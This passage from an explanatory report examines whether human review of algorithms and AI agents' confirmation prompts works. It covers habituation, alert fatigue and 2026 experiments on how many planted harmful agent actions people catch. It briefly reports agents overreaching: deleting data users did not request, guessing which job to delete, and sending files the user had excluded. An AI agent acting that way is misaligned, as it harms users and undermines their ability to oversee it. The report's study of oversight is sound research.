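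In practice, estimates from only ten harmful requests are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the careful reviewer's catch rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The random reviewer has about a one-in-four chance of catching at least one harmful request by luck, so a single catch is weak evidence of careful review. If a reviewer stops all ten, z is infinite and d′ has no finite value, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly, often by adding half a case to each cell.

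A bigger difficulty is that employers rarely know which requests were harmful. Those the reviewer approved by mistake may be discovered months later or never. Planted test cases are one way to address this problem.

When a doctor checks a machine's diagnoses, d′ measures how well the doctor tells wrong diagnoses from right ones, but not whether the doctor can find the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. It also treats every harmful case as equally bad, so a reviewer who catches nine wrong phone numbers but misses one fraudulent bank account still scores highly.

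### Decision time and override rate

Employers can measure decision time without knowing which requests were harmful. It is most useful for setting a minimum time for a meaningful review. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a sixty-word prompt takes fifteen seconds to read. If a reviewer approves hundreds of unfamiliar prompts of that length in a second each, it is safe to conclude that the reviewer did not read them.

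Decision time is easy to misread. A quick approval may come from a developer who followed the agent's work on screen and knew what was coming before the prompt appeared, or from an experienced clerk who recognised a harmless change at a glance. A slow approval can mean careful thought or an interruption. If the employer announces a minimum time, people can wait for it to pass while they look at something else.

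The override rate is the share of requests or recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. When an employer knows roughly how often the machine is wrong, a very low override rate can be a warning. If 1% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of those has only about a 1% chance of stopping no harmful requests in 500. A reviewer who rejects nothing in 500 requests therefore probably catches less than 90% of the harmful ones. The same record would be reasonable if one request in 100,000 were harmful.

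A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. When harmful requests make up a small share *p* of the total, the rate consists mostly of false alarms:

override rate = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

The careful reviewer's rejection rate is 0.9% + 2.1% = 3%. Seven out of ten of her rejections were mistakes, although she is very good at the job. The rate should also fall as the machine improves, and an auditor could mistake that for growing laziness. If a manager responds by setting a target of 3%, some reviewers would probably reject at random, which meets the target with no effort.

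A court may give more weight to decision times and overrides than to d′. If Uber could have shown that its staff regularly spent time on cases and sometimes reinstated drivers, it would have had a better argument that their involvement was real. But it would not have shown that they reinstated the right drivers. No legal text discussed here sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation could in principle comply even if its reviewers' judgement were no better than chance.

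### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, sees a deeper fault in the legal approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies require. They are poor at judging an algorithm's advice, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. Raising the requirement to "meaningful" oversight does not help if there is no evidence that people can meet it.

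Green's second point is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A public body may get permission to use a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will supervise it. The supervision doesn't work, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person supervising it instead of the officials who bought the system. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both before they adopt the system.

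Imperfect review reduces harm if the organisation would have used the system anyway. A reviewer who stops half of the harmful decisions then halves the number of people who suffer them. But imperfect review can increase harm if the organisation would not run the system without a reviewer. Suppose such a system would make ten harmful decisions a month unsupervised. Adding a reviewer who catches five raises the number of harmful decisions from zero to five. Which case is more common is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot. Without careful reviewers, an organisation would likely still use an agent that drafts office emails, but it might not use an algorithm that dismisses people.

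Courts can recognize fake oversight, as the Amsterdam court did, and the rule against solely automated decisions gave the drivers grounds to sue. This supports keeping the rule, but relying on it is harder to justify because lawsuits come after the harm and only some people can bring them. The complaint behind Uber's 2026 fine, for example, dates from 2020.

Reviewers may also fail because their employers give them bad working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's advisers had too much work and too little training, which an organisation could fix. Green could fairly answer that the fixes need testing too. The Supervisor's report warns, for example, that one such fix, explaining the machine's reasoning, may cause people to rely on the machine even more.

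Finally, human review has purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people a hearing. A driver accused of fraud may want to explain that his phone reported the wrong location, and a person can listen even if the fraud-detection system has no field for that explanation. Green's evidence about error rates doesn't count against this purpose. But the purpose mainly supports letting people contest decisions before someone who will listen. It does little to justify having a clerk approve hundreds of recommendations a day without speaking to anyone they affect.

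Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms needs testing before it is applied to every workplace, since checking a bank account number against a supplier's file is much easier than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. His demand for evidence that oversight works is harder to dismiss. A private employer has no public to consult, but it can test its reviewers on cases with known answers before the system goes live. If their d′ is close to zero, meaning they can barely tell correct outputs from errors, the employer can refuse to count them as a safeguard.

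## Why do people stop reading confirmation prompts?

A reviewer can have the authority, knowledge and time to reject a harmful action and still approve it without reading the prompt. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied this problem in people who dealt with browser warnings, cookie banners, hospital alerts and airport X-rays. They found four main causes: habituation, the rarity of harmful cases, the number of alerts, and complacency when people have other work to do. Another explanation, from economics, is that reading may not be worth the worker's time.

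### Habituation

One common explanation is that people form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it. When the next warning matches that model, they automatically rely on the model and look less at the warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested whether people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how severe the warnings were. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in the visual areas of the brain also fell with repetition. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

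Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment, because seeing 160 warnings a day inside a scanner is unlike office work. In it, 102 students saw about five warnings a day on their own phones. For 15 weekdays, the students installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. They had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as letting an app delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. At first, the students refused 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%.

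Fading attention may not explain the whole drop. No app had harmed anyone's phone, so the students may have learned that refusing was unnecessary, and each refusal meant finding another app. But a second, randomly assigned group with the same incentives saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and it still refused 76% of the time at the end. The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that the unchanging appearance made people less careful. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar advantage for changing warnings in two earlier experiments, one with brain scans and one that tracked mouse movements.

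Other experiments tested whether people notice when a familiar message changes. Vance and colleagues describe one in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. The accounts clerk in the invented example was in much the same position when the fraudster's request arrived.

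Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had grown used to harmless notifications responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the two are different. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced the effect.

Some people may already have a habit of approving prompts when they start using a new tool. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made them less likely to accept. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of licence agreements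 had trained people to click yes, but they inferred this from the clicks and did not observe the habit forming.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Laboratory studies in the 2000s gave security experts a low opinion of users. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested that opinion against 25.4 million warnings that people saw during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

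| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may trick the user) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. They clicked through far more of the certificate warnings, which often come from a badly configured server rather than an attack. This suggests that people pay attention to warnings they have reason to believe.

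Akhawe and Felt saw signs of fatigue in how people responded to Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings, and people clicked through only 57% of them and took longer to do so. Frequency may not be the only reason for the difference, because an expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked before and is therefore more surprising.

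Some of the 37-point difference between the browsers' click-through rates came from how warnings were counted, rather than from Firefox's design, which included a picture of a policeman. Firefox stored the user's decision by default and did not warn again about the same certificate. Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. Her behavior is the same in both browsers, but she clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). An employer comparing approval rates for two AI agents would have the same problem if only one of them offered "always allow". Chrome also blocked access completely to some important sites with bad certificates, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

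Extra clicks did little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but about 85% of the people who reached the last dialog went ahead. Many were still thinking, though. About a fifth of the time, people who opened that dialog unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent.

### Rare targets

People tend to miss rare things even when they are looking for them. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with on-screen search tasks, and other researchers have since found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Real targets are often rarer. Breast screening in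 North America finds cancer in three or four of every thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

A fully attentive reviewer would also miss more when harmful cases are rare, and signal detection theory explains why. The reviewer does the least damage by rejecting a request when her impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

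β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and *p* is the share of requests that are harmful. Take the careful reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 3.3 and a miss that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one request in 100 is harmful, β is about 1, and she should catch about 95% of the harmful ones. If one in 2,000 is harmful, β is about 20, and she should catch only about 77%. Her d′ is unchanged, but if she kept her old threshold, she would block about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one that came along, and that would do more damage than the extra misses.

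Real searchers do worse than this calculation implies because they also stop looking properly. Eye-tracking studies show that people often don't look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to mistake it for something harmless. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) investigated why in an online experiment with 60 people, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Each participant searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

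The group with rare targets missed more of them, replicating the older finding. People were also less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The causal claim needs more testing, because Dewis and colleagues relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts and did not randomly assign anyone to mind-wander. The rare targets were also far more common than the harmful request in the clerk's example, appearing in 10% of displays, or 200 times as often.

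The effects of rarity are hard to counteract. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. Since forcing people to slow down didn't help, delaying the Approve button with a countdown probably won't fix confirmation prompts either.

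Searching a picture is different from reading a sentence, so the numbers may not apply to confirmation prompts. The words "change bank account" in a prompt should be easier to spot than a faint tumour, but the worker still has to be reading the prompts to notice them.

### Alert load

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many overrides are justified, for instance because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading.

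Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres. The records contained roughly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year.

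Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would therefore accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference.

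These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that adding a reminder makes the same clinician less responsive. A clinician with sicker patients gets more reminders and may have better reasons to postpone them. Clinicians have also often already considered and rejected a reminder that is repeated. Overload alone doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders.

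Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians respond less to new reminders over time, as habituation would predict. They followed six new reminders for at least six months and found no such decline. But in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The difference may be due to how often each clinician saw the message, or to whether acting on it helped the patient.

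*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), the best recent test of prompt frequency outside medicine, found no significant effect on people's choices. For a week, a browser extension showed half of the participants a cookie banner at most every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour. The result is weaker evidence against fatigue than it seems, because Lin measured what people chose, and someone who always accepts cookies makes the same choice whether or not they read the banner. The participants had also presumably seen plenty of banners before the experiment, so a week with fewer may not have been enough to undo the habit.

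Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed research on wearable monitors and found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, and in some hospitals they deliberately disabled them, much as a worker might switch off an agent's prompts.

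### Complacency under workload

In this research, complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Much of it comes from a simplified flight simulator in which participants steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. The system occasionally misses a fault, and the participant has to respond. Participants did this well when watching the gauges was their only job, but they missed many more of the system's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, particularly if its reliability had stayed constant. Both experts and novices were complacent, and practice alone did not fix it.

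This seems to conflict with the finding that workload had no effect on whether the New York clinicians accepted alerts. But Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year, which is a poor measure of what else a clinician was doing when an alert appeared. In the simulator, the other tasks needed attention at the same moment.

An office worker who uses an AI agent is usually in the same position as the participant with three tasks. She hands the invoices to the agent so that she can do something else, and the prompt interrupts her. A few weeks in which the agent makes no visible mistakes may be enough to make her complacent, even if she hasn't seen hundreds of prompts.

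However, a missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A person who divides her attention sensibly between a reliable machine and urgent work will sometimes be focused on the work when the machine fails.

### When not reading is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable economic decision. Following the advice takes everyone time every day, to prevent a harm that is rare and that someone else, such as their bank, may pay for. Herley calculated that if people spent one minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the money lost to phishing. The experts who write the advice don't lose that time themselves, so they have little reason to keep it short.

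Akhawe and Felt similarly cite earlier research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false certificate warning, and they accept that clicking through such warnings may be "safe and rational". Lin found that people spent about seven seconds on each cookie banner. If every site had a banner, that time would be worth $4 per person per week at the average American wage.

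The accounts clerk's case shows how far apart the employer's interest and the worker's can be. As before, one prompt in 2,000 is harmful and each takes thirty seconds to read, which at £15 an hour is worth 12.5 pence of her time. If a harmful action runs, it costs the firm £2,000 and the clerk £50, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Reading a prompt raises her chance of catching a harmful action by 50 percentage points. The average benefit of reading one prompt is then:

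- for the firm, 1/2,000 × 0.5 × £2,000 = 50 pence
- for the clerk, 1/2,000 × 0.5 × £50 = 1.25 pence

It would be worthwhile for the firm to pay 12.5 pence for a benefit of 50 pence, but the clerk would be giving up 12.5 pence of her time for a benefit of 1.25 pence. Over forty prompts a day, careful reading would leave the firm £15 better off and the clerk £4.50 worse off. She isn't lazy or badly trained, and a reminder to read carefully would not change these amounts.

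The firm could close the gap by making the clerk's share of the loss ten times larger, at £500, where she would just break even. But she would then have a strong reason to reject anything doubtful and hide her mistakes, and most employers would rightly hesitate to fine a clerk £500 for being the victim of a fraud. The firm could instead make reading less of a burden, without raising her penalty for a mistake, by giving her twenty minutes a day for it and expecting less of her other work.

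People don't work out these fractions as they work, and many read carefully because they take pride in their work or like their colleagues. The clerk also can't know that one prompt in 2,000 is harmful. At that rate, she has about a 37% chance of seeing no harmful prompts in her first 2,000. If she sees none and judges by experience, she may put the risk at zero, which makes reading seem even less worthwhile than it is.

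People who skim to save time, as Herley argues, should slow down when the stakes are obviously high, whereas people who have habituated may not notice that the stakes have changed. The browser data partly support Herley, since people heeded warnings about malware much more often than warnings about certificates. The experiment in which only 14% of people noticed a changed dialog supports habituation. Both probably affect the same worker, who at first skims for good reasons and later skims without thinking.

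### Better wording or fewer prompts

Habituation is the cause that design can do most to reduce. If the prompt for a changed bank account looks different from the prompt for a changed phone number, a clerk is less likely to treat them as the same. Warnings whose appearance keeps changing also help, at least for a few weeks. Small visual touches are less promising. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tested coloured buttons, a social cue and a timer on cookie notices with 167 people and found no significant difference in what they clicked. In Lin's experiment, changing the order or colours of the options also had little effect.

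Better wording can also make a prompt quicker to read. If the clerk could read it in three seconds instead of thirty, the time would cost 1.25 pence, which equals what reading it is worth to her. This works only if the important fact is in the prompt itself. When Chrome put an explanation of its certificate warnings behind a link, people opened it for only 1.6% of the warnings.

Rewording prompts can't make harmful actions more common, so the firm has to change which prompts people see. It has to remove prompts for harmless actions and keep those for harmful ones. If it drops half the prompts at random, one in 2,000 of the rest is still for a harmful action, and half of the harmful actions now run without anyone seeing them. If it could remove nine tenths of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones, about one prompt in 200 would be harmful, and reading each prompt would be worth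 12.5 pence to the clerk, the same as it costs her.

Alert load is also a reason to show fewer prompts, because even a well-written one interrupts. Repeated prompts are the obvious ones to cut first, since the clerk learns little from a question she answered yesterday. Complacency is harder to reduce, because fewer interruptions help only if the clerk can put her other work aside for the ones that remain, and she may trust an agent more when it interrupts her less.

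Any filter will let some harmful actions through unseen, so reviewers have to catch a larger share of the rest to make up for it. Suppose the clerk catches 30% of harmful actions when she sees every prompt. If a filter hides a tenth of the harmful actions along with most of the harmless ones, she must catch more than a third of the harmful actions she still sees for the firm to be safer than before.

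## How many harmful actions do people catch when they approve an AI agent's steps?

Research on browser warnings and X-rays is only indirect evidence of how well people supervise AI agents. In 2026, researchers ran three experiments in which people approved or denied an agent's actions, some of them harmful. People stopped about one harmful action in seven in the largest experiment and roughly half in the two small ones.

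### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

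Anthropic reports that 143 of the 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error alone is about plus or minus two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the result to justify making automated review the default, so a low catch rate for people helped its case. It calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially that automated review stops attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

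The test environment is probably a bigger problem than the company's motive. A tester asked to approve a command that would delete a database, for instance, could reasonably assume the database was a dummy. Refusing might also have delayed the job she was paid to finish. A developer who could lose a week of her own work has more reason to check what a command does.

On the other hand, real harmful actions may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes agents that go too far while trying to help, and says this behaviour is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. The 13.6% estimate could therefore be too low or too high for developers at work.

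Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much people differ. Every tester may have had a 13.6% chance of refusing, or 13.6% of them may refuse such commands every time while the rest never do. An employer could solve the problem by choosing the right reviewers in the second case, but not in the first.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3%, their d′ (a measure of how well someone tells harmful requests from harmless ones) was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as for harmful ones, their d′ was zero and the 143 refusals were due to chance.

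### Why the catch rate fell during a session

Approval fatigue would produce a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, and the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues gives an independent reason to expect it. But each of Anthropic's testers met the dangerous command only once, so the two percentages come from different people. The company doesn't say how the researchers chose when to make the swap. Even if they chose a random moment in each session, only testers who saw more than fifty prompts could meet the command after the fiftieth. That group would include more people who click quickly, and they may miss more dangerous commands even without fatigue.

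An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands at any point in a session and hasty testers catch 5%. If 60% of the testers who see the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If everyone who sees it after 50 prompts is hasty, the late rate is 5%, even though no tester has become less attentive.

Some testers' behavior may also have changed for reasons other than fatigue. After 50 harmless prompts in a test environment, a tester may conclude that nothing there can do any damage, or she may just want to finish. A short break might help a tired tester, but it wouldn't change the mind of one who has decided that the prompts don't matter.

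It seems unlikely that people missed more of the late commands because those commands were harder to recognise. Automated review should then have missed more of them too, but its block rate stayed flat. To distinguish between the other explanations, researchers could give everyone the same number of prompts and randomly assign the position of the dangerous one.

Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, it would explain few of the misses. At the early rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 commands, only 36 more than they did. The other 870 or so misses need a different explanation. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts from using other software, and others may have formed one within the first few prompts. Shortening the sessions alone would probably not help much.

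### Approval rates in real use

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's users accept 93% of confirmation prompts. By August, its figure was 97%.

Many users may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate is weak evidence for it. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, as in the accounts clerk's example, users who caught every harmful action would reject only 0.05% of prompts for that reason. Users reject 3% of prompts in total, so almost all of the rejections would be of harmless actions whether users caught every harmful one or none.

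The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer actions that anyone would want to refuse. The group of people who see prompts may also have changed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. People who never see a prompt aren't counted in the approval rate. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 93% and 97% figures, so the method may have changed between them.

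Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. This is 13 times the rejection rate for single commands, but it doesn't mean users are 13 times as vigilant about plans, because they may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better one. A plan is also easier to read than a string of commands, and it usually comes before the work starts, when changing course takes little effort.

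Some evidence suggests that users outside the laboratory fail to stop some seriously harmful actions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. Users may not have been asked about some of these actions, because a standing rule already allowed them. The figure also excludes any harmful actions that users refused, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

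### Two small experiments with higher catch rates

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 US adults who did not work in the software industry had to allow or deny every action of a simulated assistant over a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The day's goals required 11 of the 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. The participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

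*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval interfaces in its second experiment. Twenty volunteers used the conventional one, which gave a short description of the next action. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. They rejected 45% of the harmful requests and 8.3% of the harmless ones.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
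|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 paid adults from outside the software industry | 20 unpaid volunteers |
| Harmful actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Time per prompt | Not reported | About 8 seconds (mean) | About 16 seconds (median) |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | Not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| d′ | Unknown | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The two small experiments give imprecise results. In the second, 20 people made 120 decisions about harmful requests, so the true catch rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. But both results are too far from 13.6% for chance to explain the difference.

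The number of prompts can't explain much of the difference. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions early in the session, when many of them had presumably seen no more prompts than the people in the small experiments.

A more likely reason is that the participants in both small experiments had nothing to do except review. Anthropic's testers were in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work. In the flight-simulator research on complacency, competing tasks also made people miss more. Yan's participants had also first answered eight questions about what they would want an assistant to do without asking, which may have put them on the lookout for unwanted actions.

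Harmful requests were also far more common in the small experiments, which by itself should make people readier to refuse. When harm is rare, people with a d′ of 1.8, as in Yan's group, might become so reluctant to refuse that they refuse only 3% of harmless prompts, but they would still catch about 47% of harmful ones. Their catch rate would fall to 13.6% only if they refused about 0.2% of harmless prompts. Rarity could therefore explain all of the gap or only a small part of it, depending on the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

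The wording of the prompt probably also affects how many harmful actions people catch. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and hid the tool's technical name behind an icon. A coding agent often shows the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but a person who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. OpenAI also says that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and attributes this to "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both".

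Professional testers should understand commands better than Yan's participants, which should have narrowed the gap, but it evidently didn't narrow it enough. Either the testers didn't read the commands, or they read them and didn't care what happened in a test environment.

The experiments also counted different things as harmful. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task, whether or not it did damage. The approval rates in the group that decided on every action varied a great deal:

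| Overreach action | Participants who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Someone who lets an assistant confirm a flight may have read the prompt carefully and wanted the help. If that action is excluded, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. Approving the permanent deletion of a work file is harder to defend, but a third of the participants did so during a session that lasted about 11 minutes.

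An office worker with an AI agent partly resembles both groups of participants. Her prompts are often in plain language, like Yan's, but harmful actions are rare and she has other work to do, like Anthropic's testers. Her catch rate probably falls between theirs, which is a wide range. The accounts clerk in the earlier example, who met about five harmful requests a year, would stop three of them a year at a catch rate of 60%, but only about one every eighteen months at 13.6%.

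### What a person needs to know to approve one step

Part of the difficulty is the task itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person approving an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended effects, follow the agent's plan, and remember what it has already done. They say current interfaces aren't designed to support that load on memory.

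In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a calculation on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. If the deletion had required her approval, the prompt might have identified the job by its number.

A user approving the deletion of a job would have to remember which job she meant, perhaps after an hour of doing something else. She would need to know the side effects, such as the loss of partial results, and whether people can delete their colleagues' jobs. Most importantly, she would need to know that the agent had guessed the job number. The command looks the same whether the agent looked up the number or inferred it from a similar name, so a user who reads every word of the prompt could still approve the deletion of a colleague's work.

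Office tasks have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that, several steps earlier, the agent filled the file with invoice details the user had said not to send. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't include this fact.

The agent's log may contain the missing facts, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can review them. The user, who also has her own work to do, may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

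Situation awareness is the human-factors term for a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. People lose it when they stop doing a task and only watch a machine do it. An employee who compares invoices herself knows which supplier changed its bank details and whether that seemed odd. If she gives the invoices to an agent, she has to work this out when the approval prompt appears, usually within seconds.

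Users cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Trusting the plan is a sensible way to save effort while the agent follows it. But when an agent overreaches, it has often departed from its plan, so the shortcut fails in the cases that approval prompts are meant to catch.

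Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. They also cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. But a task can feel safe even when one of its steps isn't. For example, few people would closely watch an agent tidy up old files, although the task may include a permanent deletion.

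People may learn to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out learning. Yan's participants had no training, yet they blocked most of the overreach in about eight seconds per prompt when each prompt contained most of the information they needed. The demands that Mitchell and colleagues describe are probably heaviest in long tasks, where the reasons to refuse an action are scattered over many earlier steps.

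Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and from people's accounts of their own experience. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim but can't test it, because even if fatigue caused the entire fall, the testers' attention may have recovered by the next morning, as it partly did in Vance and colleagues' brain-scan study.

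## Do people who review AI recommendations at work correct the errors?

People who check a machine's recommendations about job seekers, insurance claims or patients tend to accept them even when the recommendations are wrong. They do better when they have information that the machine lacks, or when they are more skilled at the task. A low rate of disagreement also has more possible causes here than with confirmation prompts, because a reviewer may read a case carefully, reach a different conclusion and still approve the recommendation.

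### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and picked answers from fixed lists. The software added data such as age and gender, gave each answer up to eight points, and recommended a category, but the clerk made the final decision. About 30% of people were put in the category for those with serious difficulties, where they could expect little help.

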